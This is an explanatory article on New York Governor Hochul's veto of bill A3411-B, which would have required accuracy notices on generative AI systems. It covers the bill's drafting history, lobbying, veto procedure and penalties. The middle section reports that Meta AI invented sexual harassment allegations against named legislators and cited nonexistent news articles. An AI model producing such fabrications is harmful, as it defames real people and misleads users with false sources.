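# Governor Hochul's veto of New York's AI accuracy notice bill

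## The veto and how it works in New York

On Friday 20 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed Assembly Bill 3411-B, which would have required every generative AI system to carry a notice that its outputs may be inaccurate. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns learned in training data; OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. The bill, printed as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required whoever owned, licensed or operated such a system to display the notice on the screen where people use it. The state Legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, after an AI system run by Meta generated false sexual harassment allegations against several legislators. Technology trade groups had lobbied the governor to reject it.

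A New York governor who vetoes a bill must give written objections, known as the veto message. The public knows this one through a public-radio report that quotes it, WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Hochul wrote that she supports "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" to protect consumers, but she objected to the bill's reach. She described it as an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that covered all generative AI systems "regardless of context", including those that produce artistic or expressive work not meant as fact. She wrote that it might therefore "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". The constitutional challenge was a possible conflict with federal free-speech protections.

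The practical challenge is that people who want fiction would still see the warning, as Jon Campbell, a reporter who covers the governor, described in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). For example, a person who asks a chatbot for a ghost story would also get a caution that the contents may be inaccurate. It is hard to write a rule that avoids this, because the same chatbot will also answer questions about drug doses. Hochul put the constitutional challenge more tentatively. She did not need to prove it, since a governor may veto a bill because of a doubt, though her doubt does not bind a court.

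Hochul vetoed this bill but has supported other AI regulation. In December 2025 she signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they guard against severe risks, and on the Tuesday after the veto she signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots.

### Why the outputs can be wrong, and why a notice counts as speech

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train on an enormous body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model absorbs a lot of accurate information during training because good prediction often depends on it. But the basic procedure has no step that checks whether the answer is true.

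Language models are most prone to error on subjects that their training data barely cover. Asked about the career of a little-known state legislator, a model can produce a fluent paragraph with the wrong dates and names. A false statement presented as fact in this way is called a hallucination. Later stages of training can make hallucinations more common if they reward lucky guesses and penalize wrong answers no more than "I don't know", because this favors guessing. Developers have reduced the error rate, but not to zero, by connecting models to search engines and source documents. None of this applies neatly to image generators, since a picture of a dragon, for example, may have no fact to get wrong.

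The legal half of Hochul's objection rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Courts read it as limiting the government's power to make people speak, which lawyers call compelled speech, as well as its power to censor them. In the classic case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Supreme Court held in 1943 that public schools could not force children to salute the flag and recite the pledge. Companies can claim the protection too, and an accuracy notice would require them to display a statement that the Legislature had prescribed. That alone does not make the requirement unlawful, since courts have upheld many government orders that manufacturers print ingredient lists and safety warnings.

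### From passage to the governor's desk

A bill in New York must first pass both houses of the Legislature, the 150-seat Assembly and the 63-seat Senate. A3411-B passed the Assembly on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. The bill then went eight months without further action.

The delay was lawful because the governor's time to act starts only when the Legislature presents the bill to her, and Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution sets no deadline for presenting it. The section, published online by the New York State Senate as *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014), gives her ten days after that, not counting Sundays. If she neither signs the bill nor returns it in that time, it becomes law without her signature. New York's highest court, in *King v. Cuomo* (reproduced by Cetient),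 therefore listed approval, veto, and approval by inaction as the three possible outcomes.

Once the Legislature has adjourned for good and the governor can no longer return a bill to it, any bill she does not approve within thirty days fails instead of becoming law. This is called a pocket veto. These rules seldom matter before the end of the year, because the two houses normally go home in June without formally adjourning for good. The ten-day limit therefore still applies in the autumn, and City & State's *Hochul’s year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025) describes Hochul working to meet it in December 2025.

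The Legislature legally decides when to deliver a bill, but by long custom it waits until the governor "calls up" the bill (Bragg and Mellins 2024, *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*). One reason for the custom is the number of bills. The Legislature passed more than 750 in 2026, and Hochul spoke of a long process of setting priorities among them (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). In early October more than half still awaited her decision, which *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills* described as not uncommon (King 2026). The RAISE Act also waited months for delivery, passing both houses on 12 June 2025 and reaching the governor only in December (New York Law Journal 2025).

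The custom also benefits governors. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a state senator, told Bragg and Mellins that it was to Hochul's advantage to "run out the clock" and negotiate late in the year, when few people are watching. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* predicted that she might also hold controversial bills until after the November 2026 election. The timing of this veto fits that prediction and an ordinary backlog equally well.

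A3411-B was most likely delivered to Hochul on Friday 13 November. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that it was one of 61 bills she called up that week, and *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that another bill in the batch, on food additives, reached her on the 13th. If the two bills arrived together, she had until Wednesday 25 November to act and used six of her ten days.

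### Signing, vetoing and amending

Hochul signed 40 of the 61 bills and vetoed 21, or about a third. That is a high share, but these were also her first vetoes of the year. For 2025 as a whole, New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) counted 140 vetoes among 856 bills, or just over 16 percent. About half of those vetoes were over money that the state budget had not set aside. The accuracy bill belongs instead with the consumer measures she has judged too broad or too awkward to carry out. In 2025 she rejected a health-privacy bill, arguing that its scope would leave businesses unsure what it covered. She also vetoed a bill requiring grocers to disclose their markups on delivered food, because she thought stores would struggle to provide real-time price comparisons.

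Instead of simply signing or vetoing the bill, Hochul could also have negotiated a chapter amendment, a follow-up law agreed between the governor and legislators that changes a bill she has signed. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, explains the process. The governor signs the bill as passed, usually with a memo outlining the agreed changes. The sponsors then introduce a second bill containing those changes, which the houses generally pass between January and March. The original text is the law until she signs the second bill. The agreement is not legally binding, but Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which either side had broken it.

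Hochul uses the device more than any governor before her. Bragg and Mellins found that she had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and Clark counted at least five in the November batch. The changes can be extensive. She first proposed replacing nearly the whole text of the RAISE Act with a weaker California law. WXXI News' *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* reported that she signed after legislators gave up a clause that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

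A governor who liked accuracy notices in principle but objected to their reach could therefore have signed the bill and had legislators exempt art and fiction in January. It is unclear why Hochul did not do this. Bragg and Mellins point out that a veto can mean talks over an amendment broke down, but WXXI News mentions no such talks on this bill. The exemption may also have looked too hard to draft in ten days, given how many chatbots do both creative and factual work.

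### Could the Legislature override her?

The governor returns a vetoed bill, with her objections, to the house where it began, in this case the Assembly. If two thirds of the members elected to the Assembly (100 votes) pass it again, it goes to the Senate. If two thirds of the members elected there (42 votes) also approve it, it becomes law despite the veto.

Democrats, the governor's own party, did not have the 42 Senate votes needed for an override. Ballotpedia's *New York Legislature* lists 39 Democratic senators, 22 Republicans and two empty seats as of January 2026. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) had concluded the previous summer that overrides were unlikely without a Democratic supermajority in the Senate. That reasoning holds for bills that divide the parties, but this one did not. Sixty senators had voted for an earlier version in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's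 *Requires warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems*, so an override could have lost 18 of them and still passed the Senate.

In practice, the Legislature rarely overrides vetoes. In Gotham Gazette's *New York and the Veto–Proof Legislature*, the political scientist Gerald Benjamin wrote that legislators overrode a veto concerning the Albany police in 1872 and did not override another until 1976, during New York City's fiscal crisis. Six more rounds of overrides followed, all on financial questions, the last of them in 2006 over additions to the budget. Two later attempts succeeded in only one chamber. In 2010 the Assembly voted to override the veto of an ethics bill, but the Senate did not. In 2018 the Senate voted unanimously to restore a bill on kindergarten funding, but the Assembly's speaker, Carl Heastie, declined to follow. By December 2025 New York Focus was calling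 overrides "unheard of" in Albany, even for the 60-odd bills vetoed that year that had passed without a no vote.

Legislators avoid overrides mostly because they need other things from the governor. She runs the state agencies that serve their districts, and each January she opens budget negotiations in which she has more leverage than they do. City & State's *Democrats in the NY Legislature have supermajorities. They aren’t using them* (2024) quotes Heastie calling overrides "nuclear options". In the same article, the political consultant Jake Dilemani doubted that Hochul would retaliate at all. Still, legislators are unlikely to attempt their first successful override in twenty years over a one-line notice on chatbot screens.

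Late delivery makes an override even less likely. If the Legislature had sent the bill to the governor in March, the ten days would have run out while members were still meeting in Albany, and they could have voted immediately to override a veto. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group recommended this tactic to Bragg and Mellins. After a veto on 20 November, both houses would have to return and vote before the two-year legislative session closes at the end of December.

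Bills carry over from the first year of a session to the second, as this one did after its introduction in January 2025, but not into the next session. If the houses have not revived a vetoed bill by the end of the session, it lapses, and its supporters have to introduce a new one, under a new number, and take it through both houses again. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) lists two predecessors of the accuracy bill from the 2023–2024 session, A10103 and S9450, neither of which became law. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027. Passing the same text again would probably be a poor way to get one. By the end of 2025, Hochul had vetoed the Grieving Families Act, a bill to widen damages for wrongful deaths, four years in a row, the last time after its sponsors sent it back without further changes.

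## How the bill came about and who opposed it

The accuracy bill began with false stories that a chatbot generated about some of the legislators who later voted on it. In September 2023 Meta launched Meta AI, a chatbot inside Facebook Messenger. A tipster later sent City & State, which covers New York politics, a screenshot of a conversation with it. The tipster had typed a state legislator's name and the words "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had generated a wholly fictional account of an incident and its consequences.

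City & State tried the same phrase with the names of more than a dozen legislators, of both parties and different genders, and published the results on 26 April 2024 in *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*. For most of the names, the chatbot made up similar allegations, an investigation and a punishment, typically the loss of committee assignments. In one story, a legislator resigned in a year when that person did not hold office. In another, a top official was criticized for failing to deal with a state senator named Chinedu Ochi, who does not exist. Two replies began with a statement that there was no credible evidence of harassment but then described some.

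The chatbot invented scandals about legislators including Kristen Gonzalez and Clyde Vanel, both Democrats from Queens. Gonzalez chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, and Vanel chaired the Assembly's subcommittee on the same subject. AI bills went through these two panels, so the two were best placed to write a law in response. Vanel tried the chatbot himself and got similar results.

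The errors depended heavily on how the user phrased the question. When reporters asked directly whether a named legislator had been accused of sexual harassment, Meta AI often answered correctly that it could find no such information, and added some background with links to sources. The false stories never came with links. Results also differed between the phone app and the desktop version, and depended on whether the user was logged in to Facebook. The chatbot generated no false allegations about very well-known politicians such as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Chuck Schumer.

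This pattern fits what is known about language models, which are least accurate about people who rarely appear in their training data. The links suggest that the chatbot searched the web when asked a direct question, but simply continued the text when given only a name and phrase. This is a guess, since Meta did not explain the difference. City & State also typed a legislator's name and the same phrase into the free version of ChatGPT, which produced no invented allegations. That comparison is too small to show much about how ChatGPT would have handled other questions about the same people.

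### The attorney general's letter and Meta's reply

Letitia James, the state's attorney general, wrote to Meta the day after the article appeared. Her office had run its own test and got similar results, as City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* reported. Some of the chatbot's replies cited nonexistent articles attributed to outlets such as The New York Times and CBS News, and readers are more likely to believe a false story that appears to come from a major newspaper.

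James gave Meta until 10 May to respond to five requests. She asked what the company had done about hallucinations concerning public officials and sexual harassment, how it checked facts, and what it told users about accuracy. She also asked how it was dealing with the fake citations and how users could report errors.

Meta spokesperson Kevin McAlister told City & State that the company already shared information "within the features themselves" to help users understand that the AI might return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs. After James's letter, he apologized, said Meta was working on the problem, and repeated that the company tells users responses may be wrong.

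According to Meta, the product that prompted the bill already carried the kind of notice the bill would require. The notice's wording was close to that of the bill's first version, which called for a warning that outputs "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate". McAlister did not say how prominent Meta's notice was, so the bill might have forced the company to make it easier to see. A more visible notice could have made readers less likely to believe the allegations, but it would not have stopped the chatbot from generating them.

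The episode is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can produce damaging falsehoods about real people, but it does little to show that a missing notice was to blame. Vanel's better argument was his office's finding that several common chatbots from other companies did not warn users consistently.

### The first attempt, in 2024

The state had just passed a budget that penalized some deceptive deepfakes and required disclaimers on election material made with AI. The budget did not address false statements that a chatbot generates by mistake. Gonzalez wanted to hold companies such as Meta accountable for misinformation. Vanel, a strong supporter of AI, was also concerned about misinformation but cautioned that a remedy should not stifle innovation. A short on-screen notice suited both of them because it put a duty on the companies without restricting what they could build.

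Vanel introduced his bill on 3 May 2024, one week after the first article, and Gonzalez introduced a Senate version on 15 May. In City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session*, Vanel linked the bill's quick support to the false allegations being about legislators themselves. He also said he expected no trouble with compliance, based on his conversations with chatbot owners.

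The session was due to end in early June, which left the sponsors about three weeks. The Assembly amended its version of the bill on 28 May, two days before the Senate planned to vote. Both houses must pass identical text, so the Senate put off the vote. It amended its own version on 3 June and passed it on 6 June, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The same day, the Assembly took up the Senate bill in place of its own and moved it to third reading, the last stage before a floor vote.

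The Assembly never held that vote. The bill was still at third reading when the Legislature adjourned, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). The sponsors most likely ran out of time, having lost a week to the mismatch between the two texts. The bill lapsed when the two-year session closed at the end of 2024.

### The second attempt, in 2025 and 2026

Gonzalez reintroduced the bill as S934 on 8 January 2025, and Vanel's A3411 followed on 27 January. The Senate passed S934 on 10 March and sent it to the Assembly, where it sat in the Science and Technology Committee for three months.

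On 9 June the Senate recalled S934 from the Assembly, reopened its vote and amended the bill, according to FastDemocracy. The Assembly amended A3411 the same day. The new versions, S934-A and A3411-B, were identical and somewhat milder, replacing "warning" with "notice" and dropping the mention of inappropriate outputs. The Assembly moved A3411-B to third reading on 11 June, and the Senate passed S934-A on 12 June. As in the previous year, the bill then needed only an Assembly vote to reach the governor.

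This time the bill carried over into the second year of the session, and the Assembly passed A3411-B on 28 January 2026. The partial roll call on BillSponsor shows no votes against it. Gonzalez's bill had died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate at the start of January. On 9 March she moved to replace it with the Assembly's identical bill, which the Senate passed. The bill Hochul vetoed therefore has an Assembly number and names Vanel as its main sponsor.

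The final Senate vote was 57 to 2, according to the stenographic record in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026). Senators Mark Walczyk and Alexis Weik, both Republicans, voted no and did not explain their votes on the floor. Walczyk had also been the only senator to oppose the bill in both 2025 votes, when Weik supported it.

Tracking websites give slightly different vote totals. PRIA's *Requires notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* lists the final vote as 58 to 2, and FastDemocracy's figures for the 2025 votes are also higher than those in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) records for 10 March and 12 June.

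| Senate vote | Text | Announced on the floor | Tracker's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | S934 | 59–1 | 60–1 (FastDemocracy) |
| 12 June 2025 | S934-A | 54–1 | 58–1 (FastDemocracy) |
| 9 March 2026 | A3411-B | 57–2 | 58–2 (PRIA) |

The extra votes in the trackers are always in favor. The Senate may have added the votes of late-arriving members after the clerk read out the result. The June 2025 figure is low more because of absences than doubts about the bill, since even unanimous bills got only 55 votes that afternoon.

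The lopsided votes show that the bill was popular, but not that senators had examined it closely. The Senate passed it three times, and the stenographic records for those days contain no speech about it. On 9 March 2026, the Senate dealt with it and more than a dozen other bills in a sitting that lasted 14 minutes. Hochul later cited a free-speech question that no senator had raised on the floor, though members may have discussed it in committee or in private.

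After the final vote, David Stauss, a lawyer who follows state technology laws, told Pluribus News that the measure would probably be the first of its kind in the country if Hochul signed it (*N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*). Bloomberg Government had made the same prediction about the original bill in 2024.

### Who lobbied against it

Industry groups opposed the bill long before it reached the governor. On 28 May 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an international trade group, sent its objections to the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. One was that the bill left four words undefined: "conspicuously", "consistently", "inaccurate" and "inappropriate" (CCIA, 2025). The committee approved the bill the next day. Its chairman, Steven Otis, co-sponsored the version the Legislature eventually passed.

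CCIA's complaint may still have had some effect. Twelve days after the letter, legislators removed "consistently" and "inappropriate" from the text. The timing does not prove that CCIA prompted the change, but Vanel told WXXI News after the veto that he believed he had worked with the industry on language "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms".

The Business Council of New York State, an employers' association, also opposed the amended version. In an undated memo, *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, it called consumer transparency a legitimate goal but objected to the bill's scope, definitions and penalties. It urged the sponsors to consider an exemption modeled on Colorado's law and did not ask for a veto. The exemption request suggests that the council wrote the memo between June 2025 and March 2026, while the sponsors could still amend the bill.

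Once both houses had passed the bill, opponents turned to Hochul. The long wait before delivery gave them plenty of time, and the two dated requests for a veto came five months after the final vote:

- On 11 August 2026 the American Fintech Council (2026) asked her to veto the bill. The council speaks for more than 150 companies and partners, including banks, payment firms, credit bureaus and "buy now, pay later" lenders. It argued mainly that the bill failed to distinguish general-purpose chatbots from specialized tools that financial regulation already covers.
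- On 25 August CCIA (2026) made its own request, citing unclear terms, repeated warnings that users would ignore, and the First Amendment.

CCIA's second letter, to Hochul, repeated much of its first, including a quotation from text that legislators had deleted more than a year earlier. CCIA wrote that the bill required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs might be inaccurate or inappropriate, and argued that "consistently apprise" could force companies to play an audio warning before every spoken response. The mistake was easy to make because the official summary, the New York State Assembly's *A03411 Summary*, still contained that phrase. CCIA's First Amendment objection did not depend on the deleted words, so it still applied to the final text.

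WXXI News reported that trade groups representing large technology firms, including OpenAI and Meta, had lobbied against the bill and warned of possible constitutional violations. ChatGPT already displayed an accuracy notice, and Meta had said that its own chatbot did too. A company that already displays a notice may still have reason to oppose a law requiring one, because it can reword or remove a voluntary notice whenever it likes and faces no fine if some users fail to see it.

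According to state disclosure records, Netflix and the Motion Picture Association, which represents major film studios, also lobbied the governor on the bill. WXXI News does not report which side they took or what they asked for.

Hochul's reasons for the veto closely resemble the opponents' arguments. The American Fintech Council had also used the phrase "one-size-fits-all", the Business Council had pointed to image generation and creative writing, and CCIA had raised compelled speech. This does not show that she took her reasons from them, because the phrase is common in lobbying letters and her staff could have noticed on their own that the bill covered fiction.

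### Who supported it

The bill's named supporters were nearly all legislators. Angelo Santabarbara and a member named Rosenthal joined Vanel and Otis as sponsors in the Assembly, and senators May and Webb joined Gonzalez in sponsoring the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025). City & State in 2024 and WXXI News in 2026 quoted the sponsors defending the bill but named no consumer group, union or company that backed it.

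Attorney General James came closest to being an outside ally. A week before the bill, she wrote to Meta asking what it told users about its chatbot's accuracy, which was also the subject of the bill, but she did not call for a new law in the letter. Vanel talked with chatbot owners, but he described those talks as evidence that companies could comply, not that they wanted the law.

Organized opponents publicly raised detailed objections with Hochul. No comparable group publicly urged her to sign the bill, though supporters may have written to her privately. That made a veto fairly safe politically, even though legislators had passed the bill almost unanimously.

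## What the bill required, clause by clause

A3411-B is a page and a half long. As printed in the New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), it would have added one section to the state's General Business Law that defined the systems covered, required a notice and set a penalty for omitting it. The bill's last line set the starting date. Because the text is so short, most arguments about the bill are about single words. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the sponsors rewrote the definition twice, the notice twice and the penalty once.

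| Version | Systems covered | What the notice had to tell users | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10103 (3 May 2024) | AI that generates "expressive material" and is designed for consumers | Outputs may be inaccurate | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is less, for each year |
| A10103-A and S9450 (May 2024) | Unchanged | Outputs may be inaccurate "and/or inappropriate" | Unchanged |
| A10103-B and S9450-A (2024), A3411 and S934 (January 2025) | Any AI system whose primary function is to generate content | Unchanged | Unchanged |
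| A3411-A (19 May 2025) | "Self-supervised" models that generate synthetic content | Unchanged | Up to $1,000 per user for each instance |
| A3411-B and S934-A (9 June 2025) | Unchanged | Outputs may be inaccurate | Unchanged |

### Which systems the bill covered

The bill's final text defined a generative AI system as a class of "self-supervised" models that imitate the patterns of their input data to produce "derived synthetic content", such as text, images, audio and video. A self-supervised model learns from data that nobody has labeled. The usual example is predicting the next word in a passage, where the right answer is the word that actually comes next.

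The Business Council objected that "self-supervised" would exclude many models that developers train partly or wholly on labeled examples. It added that a company using somebody else's model may not know how the developer built it. Developers of the major chatbots follow next-word training with stages in which people write sample answers or rate the model's outputs, so a company could argue that its finished chatbot is not "self-supervised" if the word is read literally. A court would probably reject that argument, because the bill's separate definition of artificial intelligence mentions large language models and generative AI, and judges avoid readings that would exclude a law's main subject. The makers of image generators would have a better case, since many of those models learn from pictures paired with captions that people wrote.

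The sponsors could have avoided the problem. In March 2025 Vanel introduced a bill on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a lasting personal relationship. The New York State Assembly's *Artificial intelligence companion models* (2025) contains the text of that bill, which had the same definition, including "self-supervised". New York enacted a companion law on 9 May 2025 that omits the word from the definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Ten days later the sponsors of the accuracy bill adopted the version that included it.

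The Business Council also doubted that "derived synthetic content" would cover systems that look up existing documents and answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Most such systems still write the answer in new words, so the definition covers them. It would not cover a tool that only returned passages word for word, but the notice is less necessary there because the tool cannot make up text.

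Other critics thought the definition was too broad. *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, mentions a trade association's complaint that the definition would cover tools companies have sold for decades. That is true of the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which covered almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, including spam filters. But the duty to display a notice applied only to generative systems. Predictive text on a phone is harder to classify, because some keyboards run small language models trained to predict words.

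The original 2025 definition was narrower than the final one in one respect, although Troutman Pepper Locke describes it as broader. The original covered only systems whose "primary function" was to generate content, which would have excluded a spreadsheet program with an added writing assistant. The final definition had no such limit, so the assistant would have needed a notice.

### Who had to display the notice

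The bill required the "owner, licensee or operator" of a system to provide the notice but defined none of these terms. One product can have all three. For example, a hotel chain might put a chatbot on its booking page using a model that it licenses from an AI developer, while a contractor runs the website. The sensible reading is that one notice on the page would satisfy the duty for all three companies. If no notice appeared, it is unclear whether the state could fine only one of them or each of them.

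The law firm Alston & Bird told clients that the bill might cover businesses that build generative models into their own products. It advised them to agree by contract who would create the notice and who would be liable for violations. A large company can negotiate such a contract, but a small shop that rents a chatbot through a website builder usually can't, and it may not control what the chat window displays. The AI companion law puts its duty only on the "operator", meaning whoever runs the companion for users or provides it to them.

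Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. They own the model but don't provide a user interface where a notice could appear. The bill made it harder to determine who had to display the notice because it defined a "system" as a class of models, whereas the companion law treats a model as one component of a larger system. A court would most likely have held whoever built the app that people use responsible.

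### What the notice had to look like

Companies had to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice on the system's user interface" that its outputs may be inaccurate. They could choose the notice's wording, type size and placement within that interface. The requirement would have changed some products, such as Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which WXXI News reported has a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type. In the spring of 2024, Vanel's office checked eight common chatbots and found that only four warned users consistently, according to City & State.

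CCIA and the Business Council both objected, correctly, that the bill did not explain what counts as conspicuous. The Legislature had recently been more specific in its law on algorithmic pricing, which Troutman Pepper Locke quotes for contrast. That law requires a disclosure in the same medium as the price, close to it, and in lettering that an average consumer can easily see and understand. The companion law, however, requires a "clear and conspicuous" notification and does not define the phrase. Consumer-protection laws have used it for decades, so a judge would have had earlier cases to follow. The uncertainty would have been greatest for companies that already display a small gray line under the text box, because they could not be sure it was conspicuous enough.

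Vanel defended the wording as intentionally flexible. His stricter companion bill prescribed the exact statement, in bold capitals of at least 16-point type unless the system spoke it aloud. A company can easily tell whether it has complied with a rule like that, but the format would fit badly on a watch or a car dashboard. Looser wording suits more devices but leaves each company to guess what a court would accept.

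CCIA's *A 3411* (2026), the August letter asking Hochul for a veto, uses outdated wording that matches A3411-A. That version, printed as the New York State Assembly's *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), was the current Assembly text for just three weeks. Of the four words that CCIA called undefined, only "inaccurate" and "conspicuously" were still in the bill. The Business Council made a similar mistake, quoting "inappropriate" in a memo about the final version.

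The lack of a definition of "inaccurate" matters less than CCIA suggested when it warned that undefined terms would invite enforcement based on subjective judgments. Compliance would have depended on whether a company displayed the notice, so nobody would have needed to decide whether a particular output was accurate. CCIA's objection to "conspicuously" still applies, since the final text only added "clearly" before it. Its questions also still apply, both about audio-only systems and about the penalty, which was the weakest part of the bill.

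### How large the penalty could be

As Vanel introduced it in January 2025, the bill set a company's penalty for failing to warn its users at $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less (New York State Assembly, *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems*, 2025). Each calendar year of noncompliance counted as a new violation. The penalty reached its $100,000 limit at 4,000 users, so a company with a million users would also have owed $100,000 a year, or ten cents per user.

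In May 2025 the sponsors replaced this formula with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and no limit on the total. Each user who did not get a notice counted as a separate violation "for each instance". The table compares the two formulas, assuming one instance per user.

| Users without a notice | January 2025 text, per year | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25,000 | Up to $1 million |
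| 4,000 | $100,000 | Up to $4 million |
| 1 million | $100,000 | Up to $1 billion |

The change therefore raised the maximum penalty fortyfold for small systems and ten-thousandfold for a system with a million users. Troutman Pepper Locke reports the opposite, giving the original penalty as $25,000 and calling it much higher than the final one. Under the original formula, which Byte Back described correctly, a company with exactly 1,000 users would have owed $25,000.

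The final maximum could be even higher because the bill did not define "instance". CCIA asked whether it meant a session, a group of related prompts or a single prompt. For a person who typed ten prompts in each of two chatbot sessions without a notice, the company could owe up to $2,000 if each session counted as an instance, or up to $20,000 if each prompt did. For a million such users, the maximum would be $2 billion or $20 billion.

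A court would probably not impose sums this large for a missing line of text. Unlike the original formula, the words "up to" would have let a judge set a far smaller amount, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. A company could also avoid the penalty by displaying the notice, which costs very little. A high maximum still matters because it affects what lawyers advise and how much a company will pay to settle.

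The Business Council also complained that the penalty applied whether or not anyone was harmed, and that companies got no time to correct an honest mistake. The complaint about harm is weaker. A user who believed a false answer could rarely prove that a notice would have changed their mind, so a law that required proof of harm would be nearly impossible to enforce. The case for a correction period is stronger because if a faulty software update hid the notice from a million users over a weekend, the company could face a maximum penalty of $1 billion even if it fixed the fault on Monday morning.

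The companion law avoids most of this by basing penalties on days instead of users. The maximum is $15,000 per day, or $30,000 for the faulty weekend and about $5.5 million for a full year. The yearly figure is high enough for a large company to notice, and a small company would not risk ruin over an accident.

### No enforcer and no regulations

Under the bill, a company that left out the notice "shall be assessed" a penalty, but the text did not specify who would assess it. Byte Back noted in early 2025 that the bill did not reserve enforcement for the attorney general, and later amendments did not name an enforcer. Alston & Bird pointed out that the bill gave private individuals no right to sue. The attorney general would probably have enforced it, because another state law already lets her take businesses to court over repeated illegal acts. By contrast, the companion law explicitly authorizes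 her to seek both penalties and a court order to stop the violation.

The lack of rulemaking power was a more serious gap. When City & State asked Vanel in May 2024 what the warnings should look like, how long they should stay on the screen and how often they should appear, he said he expected regulations to settle those details. But New York agencies can make rules only where the Legislature has authorized them, and neither his bill nor its successors authorized any agency to do so. Companies would have had to wait for lawsuits or informal guidance from the attorney general to learn what the law required. This undercuts Vanel's defense of the flexible wording, because loose wording works well when an agency can fill in the details for different kinds of product. One more sentence in the bill could have given an agency that power.

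The last clause would have made the bill take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. If Hochul had signed it on 20 November 2026 instead of vetoing it, companies would have had until 18 February 2027 to comply. That would have been enough time to add a line to a website, though perhaps not to update the software in cars and household devices. Vanel's companion bill had allowed 180 days.

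The date also affects whether Hochul could have signed the bill and fixed it afterward. A chapter amendment might not have passed until March, so the original requirement could have taken effect before an exemption for art and fiction did. Legislators could have avoided this by acting in January or by postponing the starting date in the amendment.

### The duty applied to five products

The bill is easiest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT's existing notice would probably have met the requirement, and Grok would have needed a new line on its main screen. Hochul worried about people who want fiction, but the bill did not require a separate warning on each story. One permanent line near the text box would have been enough for both someone reading fiction and someone asking about a drug dose. Readers of fiction on ChatGPT already see such a line, so the practical burden on them would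 have been slight, though this does not answer her constitutional objection.

The bill would most likely have required a notice for image generators too, since its definition listed images and videos. The first version had referred to "expressive material", so the sponsors had art in mind from the beginning. The Business Council argued that accuracy in the usual sense is irrelevant to images and creative writing. That is true of a painting of a dragon, but people also ask image generators for maps, anatomical diagrams and pictures of real events, where errors can matter. The same program makes both kinds of picture, and the company running it cannot always tell from a prompt whether the user wants a factual one. For a program that produces only cartoons or abstract art, a notice would have told users almost nothing.

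The bill's drafting was weakest for voice assistants in speakers without screens. It required the company to "display" a notice, which such a speaker cannot do. A court might have accepted a spoken notice, decided that the duty did not apply to these devices, or held that their makers had no lawful way to sell them. Judges would have avoided the last outcome because it is absurd. Even if a spoken notice counted, the American Fintech Council's *AFC Request to Veto Artificial Intelligence Warning Legislation* (2026) asked whether the assistant would have to give it at the start of a call, before each response, or at some other point.

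Once "consistently apprise" was removed, nothing in the description of the notice called for the warning before every response that CCIA feared. But the penalty clause left "instance" undefined, which could still have led a cautious company to repeat the warning so often that users might stop paying attention. The Legislature had already solved both problems for companion chatbots. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), an operator may give its notice "either verbally or in writing". It must do so at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The sponsors could have copied that rule into the accuracy bill almost word for word.

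The bill also appears to have covered a company's internal tools, such as a chatbot that answers employees' questions about vacation policy. It did not define "user", and Byte Back concluded that readers could not assume the word meant only consumers. The bill's history supports this reading. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10103B* (2024) contains all three Assembly texts from 2024, and the first two applied only to systems "designed for use by consumers". The sponsors removed that limit within a month. A court would probably infer from the deletion that they wanted a broader law, although they may only have been borrowing a more standard definition.

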